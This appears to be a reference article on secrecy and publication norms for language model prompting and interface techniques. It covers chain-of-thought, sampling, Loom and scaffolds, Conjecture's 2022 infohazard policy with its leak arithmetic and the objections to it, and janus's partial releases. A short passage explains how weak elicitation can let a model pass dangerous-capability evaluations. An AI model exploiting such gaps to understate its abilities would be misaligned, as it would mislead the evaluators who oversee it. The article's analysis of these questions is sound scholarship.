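# Infohazard policies and disclosure norms for language model prompting and interface techniques

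## What prompting and interface techniques are, and why publishing them was disputed

An infohazard policy is a research group's rule for deciding who may learn of a true and useful finding that could do harm if it spread. In the early 2020s, several groups worried about advanced AI began to apply such rules to an unusual kind of finding, better ways of using existing language models. These techniques required no new training and little money. People got more useful work from the same model by rewording a request or building a better interface for reading the output. The company Conjecture wrote a secrecy policy in 2022. The circle around the pseudonymous researcher janus published much of its work openly online. ARC Evals, now called METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, had to decide how much to reveal about the methods behind its results.

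### How a base model continues text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in, as Reynolds and McDonell describe in *Multiversal views on language models* (2021). Repeating the step produces a passage. The probability of the whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on everything before it:

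p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The draw is random, so two runs from the same text can produce very different results. A setting called temperature controls how random it is. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so every run produces the same text.

A base model gets no training beyond this kind of prediction. It treats the user's text, called the prompt, as the opening of a document and outputs a plausible continuation, which may not be an answer. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) discuss what happens when GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, is given "Translate French to English:" and a French sentence. Most often, when this fails, the model writes another French sentence, which is a reasonable guess because one French sentence is often followed by another. Their fix was to put "French:" before the source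 sentence and "English:" after it, so that little besides a translation would be a plausible continuation.

On a mid-sized version of GPT-3, that layout scored 33.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. OpenAI's own wording scored 18.7 when Reynolds and McDonell reran it, and 27.9 with ten worked examples added. Changing a few characters of formatting, with no examples, had raised the score by more than ten points. However, on a smaller version the ten-example prompt scored slightly higher than the new layout, and OpenAI's published score with 64 examples was higher than any the new layout achieved.

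A model tuned as an assistant has had further training that rewards helpful replies, so a plain request usually gets one. The distinction between base models and assistants has since become less clear. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (Alice AI Team at Yandex, 2026) describes a base model whose pretraining ends with 280 billion tokens of reasoning and agent material. Base models are still sensitive to the prompt, however. When the Yandex team tested a rival base model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, it solved 38.1% of the programming problems in the LiveCodeBench test with one worked example in the prompt. With no examples, it scored close to zero on a group of hard reasoning tests that included LiveCodeBench, in every setting the team tried.

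### One question asked three ways

A small problem in Reynolds and McDonell's paper on prompts illustrates most of the main points of this section. The problem is to find f(f(3)), where f(x) = x · x. The inner step gives 9, and 9 squared is 81.

Suppose the prompt states the problem and ends with "The answer is". The model must then produce the number in a single pass through its network, without writing out intermediate steps. The number may be right, but the user cannot tell from the output.

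Reynolds and McDonell instead added the sentence "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." GPT-3 then wrote out its working, correctly stated that f(3) is 9, and concluded that the answer was 27. It had multiplied three threes together instead of squaring nine. Written reasoning doesn't guarantee a correct answer, but it lets a reader find where the error occurred.

They ran this at temperature zero, so every rerun would end in 27. A user could raise the temperature, go back to the point just before the mistake, and ask for five continuations. If one of them gives 9 · 9 = 81, a user who knows this is correct will pick it and continue from there. None of this changes the model. Researchers call this elicitation, which means using prompts, sampling, tools or surrounding code to get a trained model to show abilities it already has.

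### The main techniques

A prompting technique is a reusable way of wording or structuring the input. The best known is chain-of-thought, in which the prompt leads the model to write intermediate steps before its answer. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) elicited these steps by adding one sentence, "Let's think step by step", and used a second prompt to extract the final answer. This raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems. That version already had some tuning to follow instructions, so the effect is not limited to base models. The added sentence did not improve results on common-sense questions.

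Developers now fine-tune models for chain-of-thought, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Adding the old sentence to a prompt can make the answers worse if the model already reasons at length. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) cites tests of OpenAI's o1-preview in which the sentence lowered accuracy by up to 36.3%. Prompting techniques can therefore become obsolete, and keeping one secret may have little value after a model generation or two.

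Other gains come from the way software picks the output. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, left the model unchanged and drew passages in proportion to p(x)⁴ instead of p(x), the probability the model assigns to a passage, which makes likely passages more likely. Nobody can compute that distribution over all possible passages, so their program approximates it. It writes a stretch of text, goes back to a random point, rewrites everything from there, and keeps the old or new version by a rule that favours the one with the higher probability under the base model. On a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% after reinforcement learning. Lowering the temperature alone reached 69.0%, so the rewriting procedure added about six points, while generating nearly nine times the usual number of tokens.

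An interface technique changes what the user sees and can do. Loom, which janus built, displays many continuations as a tree. The user can read the branches, edit them, and continue from any of them. Reynolds and McDonell's account of the early versions describes adaptive branching, in which the program forks where several tokens are plausible, because a fork where the model gives one token more than 99% probability would yield only incoherent text. Their evidence that the tool helped was slight. Five testers wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages of stories with it, and three reported a new sense of creative freedom.

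Tests that allow several attempts give firmer numbers for the value of choosing among a model's answers. Yandex's model solved 60.4% of LiveCodeBench problems in one try, and 82.9% at least once in eight tries. Choosing among the eight could therefore add up to 22.5 points, but only if the person choosing can tell a correct program from a broken one.

A language model agent is a model run inside code, called a scaffold, that lets it plan, use tools such as web search, read the results and continue over many steps. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that require browsing and file reading. One scaffold alternated reasoning and action, another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a whole plan before acting. On the harder questions, the score of Anthropic's Claude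 Opus 4.7 varied by 28 percentage points depending on the scaffold when runs spoiled by a software defect were excluded, and by 14 when they were counted as failures. The simplest scaffold also had a somewhat different set of tools, which may explain part of the gap. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but on the harder questions, with the spoiled runs excluded, the strongest Anthropic model gained the most.

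This is why safety testers care about elicitation as much as product builders do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that raising the token allowance on a hard mathematics test from one million to ten million increased scores by 11.7 points on average, though the gain varied widely between models. Scores on a medical test hardly changed. The paper warns that a low score may reflect the test's set-up rather than the model's ability. A model can therefore pass a test of dangerous abilities because the testers did not try hard enough to elicit them.

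### What there is to publish

A group with a new technique holds several separable things, and it can release some without the others.

| What a group can publish | Example | What a copier still needs |
|---|---|---|
| The general idea | Show continuations as a tree | A programmer and some time |
| Exact prompts | "Let's think step by step" | Nothing beyond the sentence and a model |
| Working software | Loom's code | Access to a model, and some patience |
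| Transcripts | Logs of an agent's runs | The work of inferring the method |
| The news that something works | A high score with no method given | A search of their own |

Both Loom's software and the idea behind it spread to other programmers. The index Ecosyste.ms dates the public code to 12 February 2021 and, in a count from April 2024, lists 64 forks, which are copies that other programmers made for their own use. On the code's download page, *loom*, socketteer warns that it is unstable and poorly documented. Another programmer rebuilt it for the note-taking program Obsidian, and the *Loom plugin for Obsidian* is meant to be easier to use than the original. Withholding the code while describing the tree would have delayed a competent imitator by some weeks, perhaps less.

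A prompt can be copied exactly but may not work well on a different task. Kojima and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompts with worked examples did worse when the examples were of a different type from the task. Their one-line prompt needed no such matching, which made it both more useful and harder to contain.

Transcripts fall somewhere in between. An agent's log shows the wording of each instruction and the order of steps, so a careful reader can reconstruct much of the technique. A finished text from Loom reveals less because it omits the rejected branches.

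Revealing that a technique works may be harmful even without explaining how. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) points out in *Information Hazards* that showing something is possible, as with the nuclear bomb, makes others more likely to attempt it and succeed. He adds that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices it infers that the secret is valuable. A group that announces it is withholding a powerful prompt has therefore already revealed that such a prompt exists.

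### Two meanings of "infohazard"

Bostrom also coined the term "information hazard", which he defined as a risk from spreading true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The short form "infohazard" came later and brought confusion, because the definition covers both information that harms the person who hears it and information that endangers everyone else while leaving the hearer unharmed or even better off.

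Bostrom's typology sorts hazards in two ways. By the form in which information travels, he distinguishes:

- data hazards, from specifics such as a pathogen's genetic sequence
- idea hazards, from a general idea without the details
- attention hazards, from pointing at something already public
- template hazards, from an example that others imitate
- signalling hazards, from what a statement reveals about its sender
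- evocation hazards, from a vivid manner of presentation

Bostrom also sorts information hazards by effect, with categories that include risks involving an adversary or competitor, damage to markets and social norms, spoiled experiences, and risks from technological development. Exact prompts and code count as data hazards, and the concept of a tree of continuations counts as an idea hazard. A survey that gathered scattered prompting tricks from forums would be an attention hazard even if every trick in it were old. The typology helps a group notice a risk but not decide whether to publish, and Bostrom expressly declined to weigh the harms of information against its benefits.

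Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, objected to the double meaning. Yudkowsky (2022), in *Don't use infohazard for collectively destructive info*, wanted to reserve "infohazard" for information that a person would ask not to hear, such as the ending of a novel they are halfway through. Reading the genetic sequence of smallpox, by contrast, harms nobody's mind, but everyone is safer if nobody has it. Yudkowsky feared that the strange, almost mystical air of the personal kind would carry over to this more mundane kind. After trying "sociohazard" and "outfohazard", he settled on "exfohazard" for the collective kind.

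The new word, "exfohazard", was only partly adopted. One later reviewer of the post defended Bostrom's broad usage because people in biodefence work with it, and had earlier proposed "cognitohazard" for information that harms the person who knows it. Conjecture's rules, which appeared two weeks after Yudkowsky's post, are listed under *Information Hazards* on the forum LessWrong as "Internal Infohazard Policy", while later titles on the same list use "exfohazard". In arguments over language model techniques, then, "infohazard" usually means information whose spread raises the risk of harm to everyone, above all by speeding up AI capabilities.

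### The dispute

A prompt that improves a model's reasoning works for anyone who uses it. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, want such prompts to use models as assistants and test them properly. Capabilities researchers, who make the systems more powerful, want them for better products and higher scores. Reynolds and McDonell named both purposes in 2021, when they called for new methods to evaluate models and extract useful work from them. Spillover is the use of a method made for alignment research in capabilities research, and it is hard to see what could prevent it once a one-sentence technique is published.

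People who favour withholding can draw on Bostrom's discussion of military research. A country far ahead in weapons may gain little from rushing to develop the next generation, because its inventions leak, possibly faster as its lead widens, and rushing then only brings both sides to more destructive arms sooner. The analogy fits a small safety group imperfectly, because such a group is not ahead in building models. But it may be ahead for a while in knowing what a model can do, and it gives up that lead by publishing.

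One argument against withholding a technique is that others will find it anyway. By the time Reynolds and McDonell wrote, users of GPT-3 had already posted dialogues online that led it through mathematics problems step by step. If many people are experimenting with the same public model, one group's silence may delay discovery only briefly, while keeping the method from other alignment researchers in the meantime.

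People also disagree about overhang, the ability that existing models have but nobody has yet learned to elicit. Publishing techniques as they are found reduces the overhang gradually, and developers and governments can observe the change. Withholding them delays the use of this ability, but a later discovery could then release much of it at once. Which is safer depends on how soon others would have found the technique and whether anyone uses the delay for safety work, and a group that has found a new prompt has to guess at both.

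## Setting a rule in advance with Conjecture's 2022 policy

Conjecture, an alignment company in London, tried to decide as much as it could before any particular finding came up. Its mid-2022 policy set out who could learn about a project, who could allow more people to learn about it, and what would happen to anyone who leaked on purpose. The policy gave much less guidance on how to tell which findings are dangerous, which is the harder task for prompts and interfaces.

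### From EleutherAI to Conjecture

Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, worked on an open project before he adopted secrecy. According to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, he founded EleutherAI with Sid Black and Leo Gao in July 2020, at first to replicate GPT-3. In June 2021 the group released GPT-J-6B, then the largest open-source model of GPT-3's kind. Leahy defended such releases in a public question session, adamShimi's *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (2022). He argued that the danger came from people knowing that large language models were possible and improved predictably with scale. Releasing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, would in his view help alignment researchers more than it would speed anyone up.

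Leahy has said that EleutherAI delayed or withheld some discoveries because they might advance capabilities, and that it would not have released a model stronger than the best existing ones. But its members worked in a public community, where a finding could spread before anyone had considered whether to share it. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, an anonymous June 2023 critique of Conjecture, reports that Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, and others had privately warned Leahy that an open-source collective would be hard to control.

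Leahy, Black and Gabriel Alfour started Conjecture as a for-profit company in March 2022, with non-disclosure as the default. Leahy expected serious alignment work on current models to produce capability gains as a by-product. A model that ignores its instructions is less useful, so making it follow them lets people do more with it. The default was meant to make any spread of information intentional. A company that keeps a finding private at first can still publish it after thinking the matter through, but nobody can take it back once it is out.

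The anonymous critics saw this as a swing from one extreme to the other, with little public explanation. Leahy has repeatedly denied any such shift. He says EleutherAI always chose what to release, and that Conjecture was stricter partly because a company can maintain a kind of security that a volunteer community can't.

Conjecture gave an early example of the new default in the April 2022 question session, some months before the written policy. A reader asked whether interpretability tools, which researchers use to study a model's internal workings, would extend from current models to more general systems. Leahy answered that Conjecture expected they would, but that explaining why might be infohazardous and would first need internal review. Another reader later asked about the outcome of the review and got no answer in the thread, so outsiders can't tell whether Conjecture withheld the explanation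 after careful review or forgot the question.

### The three levels and who controls them

Conjecture (2022) published its *Internal Infohazard Policy* on 29 July 2022. The rules, copied from an internal document, apply to employees, interns and collaborators. They cover only information that bears on the capabilities of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, and not information that could only cause bad press or embarrassment. Conjecture wanted outsiders to hold it to the rules. It also hoped other groups would adopt similar ones, because two organisations can talk more freely when both know what they may share. The only real sanction between organisations was damage to reputation, which Conjecture thought was enough in such a small field.

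Every project gets a disclosure level, which sets who may know about it. Only named individuals may know about a secret project. A private project may be shared within a group, such as the whole company, or Conjecture together with Redwood Research, another alignment organisation. Anyone may know about a public project, and Conjecture treats making a project public as irreversible. It advised staff to use "private" sparingly because it is unclear exactly who belongs to a group.

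The label goes on a whole project or code repository where possible, because single ideas are very hard to keep track of. This restricts harmless material along with the hazardous part, but Conjecture accepted that in order to have fewer secrets to remember.

Each secret or private project has an access document that lists who knows about it and includes a whitelist of details members may share more widely. Everyone who knows the secret must agree in writing to each whitelisted item, and even then the item only becomes private. Mentioning anything else connected with the project breaks the policy. Conjecture acknowledged that the document is itself a minor security risk, since a thief could use it to find out whom to ask.

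One person, the infohazard coordinator, knows about every secret and private project. The policy gave this job to Leahy, with Alfour, Black and a colleague named Adam next in line. The coordinator helps set levels and settles doubtful cases. Conjecture also wanted whoever was leading the company to know everything it was working on and what it had decided not to work on.

Anyone can ask the coordinator to start a project as secret, and the default answer is yes. To refuse, Leahy has to show that the case is complicated enough to justify refusing. Any new technical or conceptual project that could "conceivably lead to capabilities progress" is supposed to begin as secret. Moving a project to another category later requires involving more people.

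| Step | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Start a project as secret | One request, which the coordinator accepts by default |
| Add a person to a secret project | The project leader discusses it and every member may object; the coordinator settles objections and holds a final veto |
| Secret to private | Every member and the coordinator agree |
| Private to public | Every member agrees, and so does a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
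| Public or private to secret | The proposer makes the case; the coordinator, and usually the project leader, agree |

The rules in the table are deliberately asymmetric. One person can start a secret, but releasing it takes two rounds of unanimity and an outside vote. This requirement guards against the unilateralist's curse, the problem that when many people can each release something alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. Under Conjecture's rules, even the most cautious member can block a release.

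For the outside vote, Conjecture suggested Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, all well-known alignment researchers. It was still approaching people when it published the rules and asked readers for other names. For joint projects, both organisations would pick an adjudicator they trusted.

Much of the remaining text concerns ordinary conduct. Staff should pass on secret and private information by word of mouth where they can, because writing leaves traces, and remember that a shared Google document keeps deleted passages in its version history. If someone at an "alignment coffee-time" brings up an idea close to a secret project, the employee may listen but may not respond in kind, even if the chance to talk will not come again. The attached advice is usually to avoid implying that there are infohazards at all and to talk about other work. This conflicts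 with another instruction once someone asks directly, because the employee should then admit that a policy of withholding exists and explain why.

Anyone who deliberately leaks a secret loses their job, including senior leaders. The coordinator decides whether a leak was deliberate and must explain the verdict to the others who know the secret. If Leahy is suspected, Alfour judges the case, possibly with outsiders. Conjecture promised leniency for honest mistakes, especially in the first months, because it wanted people to report them quickly. It also asked staff to sign nondisclosure agreements that restate the policy.

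Conjecture expected secrecy to strain its staff. Many were young immigrants whose friends were mostly their colleagues, and a lonely or stressed person is more likely to reveal secrets. It therefore suggested, but did not guarantee, ensuring that nobody worked only on secret projects and letting a trusted confidant know the outline of a secret project without the details. The whole company was to discuss the policy every quarter, when project leaders would also update their access documents.

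### The leak arithmetic

Conjecture justified the separation of projects with a short calculation. If each person keeps every secret with probability p, and people behave independently, then the probability that all n of them do so is

P(no leak) = pⁿ

Conjecture calculated this for 30 people. The five-person column below comes from the same formula and shows what a small project group gains.

| Chance that each person keeps every secret | All 30 do | All 5 do |
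|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 95% |
| 95% | 21% | 77% |
| 90% | 4% | 59% |

Conjecture concluded from its figures that secrets shared with the whole company "will leak out". That is fair for the lower two rows, but at 99% reliability the odds are nearly three to one that nothing leaks. The conclusion depends on how reliable people are, and the percentages are hypothetical. To have a 95% chance of no leak among 30 people, each would need to be about 99.8% reliable.

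The formula also assumes that people leak independently of one another. Colleagues share training, managers and chat channels, so their leaks probably cluster. If either everyone kept quiet or everyone talked, the chance of no leak at 95% reliability would be 95% instead of 21%. A real office is presumably somewhere in between, which makes company-wide secrets safer than the table suggests, though by an unknown amount.

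Conjecture also doesn't specify a time period for its percentages, although it observes elsewhere in the same document that a secret is easier to keep for one month than for ten years. Its calculation treats all leaks as equally harmful, even though a hint dropped to a friend does less damage than code posted online.

Separating projects limits how much each leak reveals, a benefit that the calculation doesn't show directly. Suppose 30 people, each 95% reliable, hold six secrets, and anyone who leaks reveals everything they know. If everyone knows all six, the company loses an average of 4.7 secrets. If each secret belongs to its own group of five, the average loss falls to 1.4. The chance that nothing leaks is 21% in both cases, because the same 30 people still have to keep quiet. This example leaves out the coordinator, who knows all six secrets and could still leak them all.

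The formula includes only the people who already know the secret. For a prompting technique, its larger omission is the chance that outsiders discover the technique independently.

### Where prompting fits

Conjecture listed five things it would presume to be infohazards: code that trains networks faster, a new technique for doing so, a specific new theory that leads to such techniques, the news that Conjecture has used a published technique for faster training, and the news that it is interested in using one. All five concern training, and the list does not include prompts, sampling, interfaces or agents, which get more out of a model after training.

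The policy's general wording covers anything related to AGI capabilities, and a prompt that makes a model reason better could conceivably lead to capabilities progress. On that reading, almost every useful prompting technique would start out secret. But Conjecture also wrote that it should explicitly extend the policy's scope if it wanted to hide other kinds of information, so a researcher could reasonably conclude that elicitation was outside the rules until Conjecture extended them.

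This mattered in practice at Conjecture because janus, who built Loom, worked there. According to the 2023 critique, janus was two people publishing under one pseudonym, and they left in late 2022. In September 2022, about five weeks after the policy appeared, janus published *Simulators*, an essay on how to understand GPT-like models. So the rules did not keep all conceptual work on base models inside the company, although outsiders can't tell whether anyone reviewed the essay first or what other work went unpublished.

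The last two examples on the list are odd when applied to prompting. Conjecture wanted to hide its use of published methods because its interest would draw attention to them, which Bostrom called an attention hazard. By the same reasoning, an employee in 2022 should not have revealed that the company used "Let's think step by step", which Kojima and colleagues had already published. This caution makes some sense for an obscure training trick, but it would have protected nothing when thousands of people were already using the prompt.

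### An invented prompt goes through the procedure

In this invented example, a Conjecture researcher on a public project finds that a base model solves more mathematics problems when the prompt looks like a marked exam script, with a wrong attempt, an examiner's note on the error, and a space for the corrected solution. The model solves 104 of 200 problems with this prompt, up from 80. The researcher wants to tell a friend who tests models for dangerous abilities at another organisation.

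The researcher must first decide whether the policy applies. Conjecture advised staff to treat a doubtful idea as infohazardous until they had checked with the project leader. In one of its worked scenarios, though, it allowed staff to discuss an idea freely if the chance of a capability boost was low and the idea would help alignment. That criterion suits an experiment nobody has run yet, but here the boost has already happened. The researcher instead has to judge whether 24 extra problems on one test amount to progress that matters, whether the trick would work on other models, and how soon somebody else would think of it. The policy gives no threshold for any of these.

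Suppose the researcher goes to the coordinator. Together with the project leader, they work through a set list: what information the project covers, in what forms it already exists, who knows and who should know, and which level to propose. The first item is already difficult, because the secret could be the exact wording, the general idea of showing a model corrected mistakes, or just the score. Protecting only the wording would leave a colleague free to reveal the idea in conversation, but protecting the idea may restrict something teachers have done for centuries. The prompt also exists in a notebook and some chat messages, which the team must move to a restricted folder. If the researcher used another company's model, the prompt may also be in that company's logs, where Conjecture's permissions have no effect.

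Nobody on the list is required to consider how publication would benefit the world, so the project becomes secret by default. The access document names the researcher, three colleagues and Leahy.

The researcher then asks the project leader about sharing the prompt with the friend. The leader informs the other members, and one of them objects because the friend's employer publishes detailed reports. Leahy has the final word and approves sharing it. The friend can now use the prompt to test models more thoroughly, but can't describe the method in a published evaluation, which makes the results harder for others to check.

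Later the group decides it wants to publish. All six people must agree, and then so must a strong majority of outside reviewers. The reviewers have to see the prompt to judge it, so if there are four of them, ten people now know it. By Conjecture's formula, if each person is 95% reliable, asking for permission to publish lowers the chance that everyone keeps quiet from 74% to 60%.

While the reviewers are reading, a hobbyist posts a very similar prompt on a forum. The rules don't automatically lower the project's level. A member has to propose the change and go through the same votes, and if the fourth example on Conjecture's list extends to prompting, staff shouldn't even confirm that they use the hobbyist's version. The quarterly review covers the access list and the whitelist, but not whether outsiders have already found the secret.

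### Objections to the design

Readers objected as soon as the policy was public. One, from Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, disliked consensus decisions in any group that needs to move fast. They preferred to give each decision to one person, perhaps letting several colleagues together block it. Another pointed out that the more people at Conjecture know a secret, the harder it becomes to make it private, and called this a minor bug.

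The second complaint can be quantified by multiplying individual probabilities, as with the chance of keeping a secret. If each member independently favours release with probability 90%, a group of five unanimously favours it 59% of the time and a group of twelve 28% of the time. These figures are too pessimistic, because people discuss and persuade each other. But a technique that many colleagues find useful will have a long access list, which makes it the hardest to release.

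Outside review was also likely to be slow. The Lightcone reader had found that outsiders take months to finish a task that should take days, and suggested that the reviewers agree beforehand to vote within a month or so. Prompting techniques go out of date so quickly that a late approval can have the same effect as a refusal.

The same reader worried about the coordinator, who would handle requests from every secret project at once. They suggested deadlines for replies: the same day for a question about sharing a private project, two days for a request to add someone to a secret one, and five working days for a proposed change of level. They expected that without such deadlines, teams would bring in useful collaborators late or not at all. They also thought Leahy would find it hard to plan strategy if nobody else in the company knew everything, and recommended that a second person know all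 the secrets.

*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* raises an accountability problem with the coordinator's role. Because only the chief executive could see all of Conjecture's work, staff might be unable to evaluate the company's strategy or even tell whether it was adding to AI risk. The critics were unsure how serious this was at the level of secrecy Conjecture then had, and otherwise considered the policy a fairly standard way to separate research, similar to arrangements at hedge funds or in classified work. Giving a second person full access would help with both complaints, though how much would depend on the person. By Conjecture's formula, this would increase the risk of a leak only slightly, since adding a sixth person to a group of five, each 95% reliable, lowers the chance of no leak from 77% to 74%.

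A commenter on Conjecture's Effective Altruism Forum post of the policy raised a more basic concern, that reducing communication inside the company could do more harm than the leaks it prevented. Conjecture had partly conceded this in the policy, writing that most ideas are not solutions and have value only because people share them. It published no estimate of the trade-off, and probably could not have made one before trying the rules.

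Another reader wanted help deciding whether a given idea was infohazardous, but found that Conjecture had written a process document. Apart from the five examples, the policy left that judgement to project leaders and the coordinator. This is the most damaging objection for prompting, because the procedure works well only after somebody has decided that a technique is dangerous. Conjecture knew about the gap, and in the July post it promised to revisit the clause on assigning levels after some months and write better guidelines. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), a version on its own site that is apparently a later edit, contains neither the promise nor the guidelines. It also omits the suggested outside reviewers, although the passage on investigating Leahy for a leak still refers to a list of trusted sources "above".

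The anonymous critics added that, as far as they knew, the policy had no legal force and that Conjecture's leaders could abandon it at any time. The nondisclosure agreements may well bind an employee who wants to talk, but they don't stop the founders from changing the rules, loosening a project's level or dropping the outside reviewers.

A reader suggested in the comments that Conjecture prepare approved statements about its capabilities, check in advance what they might reveal, and have staff rehearse them. This would have taken little effort. The whitelists partly serve the same purpose, but a rehearsed statement is more useful in conversation than a list of permitted facts.

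### Who adopted it, and what became of it

Conjecture had hoped that other organisations would copy the policy or write their own. In November 2022, *Conjecture* (Leahy, Black and colleagues, 2022), a retrospective on the company's first eight months, reported that many people and organisations had praised the policy, but none had publicly committed to anything similar, and the company knew of only one that had done so privately. It added that new state-of-the-art systems kept appearing with no sign of slowing. Four months is a short time to judge a new norm, but the lack of adoption undercuts one of the policy's main purposes, because an organisation with strict rules gains little freedom to talk if its partners have no such rules.

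Evidence that other groups were later interested in the policy is easier to find than evidence that they adopted it. Orthogonal, a group that works on the mathematical theory of AI agents, linked to the policy in its April 2023 launch announcement. The link shows that the founders had the policy in mind, but not that they adopted its levels, votes or coordinator.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest safety groups, had made non-disclosure its default for new research years before Conjecture's policy. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says it decides case by case and treats no research area as automatically safe to publish. It weighs the expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and sends difficult cases to a formal infohazard review. Conjecture's procedure for assigning levels doesn't name these criteria, but its policy does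 specify who votes, who can veto and what happens to a leaker, which Anthropic's short description omits. An outsider would need both kinds of detail to predict what either company would do with a new prompt.

Conjecture applied its policy for a while. The retrospective describes it as binding on all employees. In the same document the company, having judged its own progress on alignment harshly, resolved to publish faster and with less polish, except for infohazardous information, which would stay siloed. In June 2023 the anonymous critics wrote that Conjecture was withholding details of its new research plan under the policy. The plan, called cognitive emulation, was to try to build limited systems that reason in humanlike ways. These are signs that the company used the rules, but they don't show how many projects it classified, how often anyone asked for a release, or whether the panel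 of outside reviewers ever met.

Less public information is available for 2025 and 2026. The policy is still on Conjecture's website, but that alone doesn't show that anyone applies it. According to Wikipedia, Leahy announced in March 2026 that the Conjecture chapter was coming to an end. ControlAI's *Connor Leahy* lists him, the policy's original coordinator, as US Executive Director of ControlAI, which campaigns on the risks of superintelligent AI. The later version of the policy passes the coordinator's job down a list of posts, from chief executive to chief strategy officer, chief technology officer and research leads, but has no provision for who may release a secret project once those posts are empty.

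## Choosing how much of a tool or method to release

Conjecture's levels controlled who could know about a project, while the base-model users around janus more often had to decide how much of a project to release. They could describe an interface in a paper, post rough code for it, keep a better version for people who asked, and leave related essays in draft. They did all of these between 2020 and 2026, usually without explaining why.

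### The release history of Loom

Loom grew out of janus's frustration with AI Dungeon, a text adventure from the company Latitude that was the public's only way to use GPT-3 in the summer of 2020. janus recalls this period in an appendix to *Cyborgism* (2023), which janus co-wrote with Nicholas Kees. The game showed one continuation at a time, and each retry took about 15 seconds. janus at first saved the alternatives in linked documents, then wrote a web app that ran many copies of the game at once and displayed up to a dozen continuations side by side. janus made Loom after getting direct access to GPT-3.

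Ecosyste.ms dates the Python version to 12 February 2021, but that is when the repository began, not necessarily when it became public, so outsiders may have got the code somewhat later. That same month, Reynolds and McDonell described an early version of the interface in their multiverse paper and called for others to explore new interfaces of this kind. They also put a version of that paper in the proceedings of a 2021 workshop, and their paper on prompt programming came out the same year. None of this shows any sign of caution.

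Besides the basic tree, the public code included a "block multiverse" mode, which plots possible continuations as blocks that the user can click to zoom in on, and commands for swapping a single token for one the model nearly chose. But a newcomer had to install Python and several libraries, supply a key for a paid model, and load a saved tree before reading anything. socketteer, whose GitHub account hosts Loom, says one reason the code was rough is that it was still changing.

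By early 2023, there were better versions of Loom that the public couldn't download. A reader of *Cyborgism* who found Loom fun but frustrating asked for a video. The reply linked to a video and a playlist, called the open Python version old and difficult, and said the newer ones were "proprietary or not publicly accessible". Anyone interested could send a private message.

*The Compleat Cybornaut*, a beginner's guide from May 2023, describes Loom as originally built for Latitude and its successor, Bonsai, as Conjecture's intellectual property. The account by janus mentions AI Dungeon but no arrangement with Latitude. Python Loom and Worldspider, an extension for a popular code editor, were easier to get. Conjecture's infohazard policy might have covered Bonsai, but a company that owns a product has ordinary reasons not to give it away, and nobody in these exchanges calls Bonsai dangerous.

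The old version of Loom stayed available and slowly gained users. Its repository, by socketteer, had 959 GitHub stars in April 2024 and 1,347 in May 2026. The setup instructions now cover running Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024, on the user's own computer. A Loom user who runs a base model locally doesn't need a company's permission and leaves no prompts in anyone else's logs. An undated manual for an "alpha release" of Loom includes a glossary and step-by-step guides, so at least one later version was meant for people outside the original circle.

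Some of the writing also went unpublished. janus published *Simulators* in September 2022 and by February 2023 was referring to "unpublished sequels". In a May 2023 comment on *The Compleat Cybornaut*, janus called several of these posts "sadly still unpublished" and named an idea they developed, that a language model works like a solver that fills in text to satisfy constraints. janus gave no reason for the delay, but the word "sadly" and the public mention of the idea suggest that the posts were more likely unfinished than deliberately withheld.

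### The barriers proposed in *Cyborgism*

Kees and janus wanted to use base models to speed up alignment research without turning them into agents. A person would steer with tools like Loom, and the model would supply many varied continuations. They listed what base models do badly, such as pursuing a goal, keeping to a long thread, staying in touch with reality and behaving reliably. Most developers treat these as faults to fix, but Kees and janus thought that fixing them was the same work as building a dangerous agent. Their main safeguard was therefore to choose carefully what to build, and restrictions on release were secondary.

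The safeguard has a weakness, which they pointed out. Each time a Loom user picks one branch over another, the choice records a human judgement, and it will always be tempting to collect those records and train a model to make the choices itself. In the appendix, janus lists training on human feedback and on personal interaction data among the directions that look most valuable. A group that releases Loom's code may therefore still want to keep its users' logs private.

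The main worry in *Cyborgism* was that capabilities researchers would pick up the tools. *Cyborgism* calls this the weakest link in the plan and lists measures against it, from least to most strict. The middle columns of the table below assess each measure, and the last column compares it with what had happened to Loom.

| Measure | What it holds back | What gets out anyway | Loom in early 2023 |
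|---|---|---|---|
| No public demonstrations | The sight of the tool working | Written descriptions | Videos were public |
| No tools that work out of the box | Casual users | Code, for anyone willing to set it up | The public version was awkward to use |
| Closed source for significant parts | The code | The idea, which a programmer can rebuild | Newer versions were closed |
| Restricted access | Use by strangers | Whatever users learn and repeat | Newer versions were available on request |
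| Abandoning the direction | Further development | Everything already released | Work continued |

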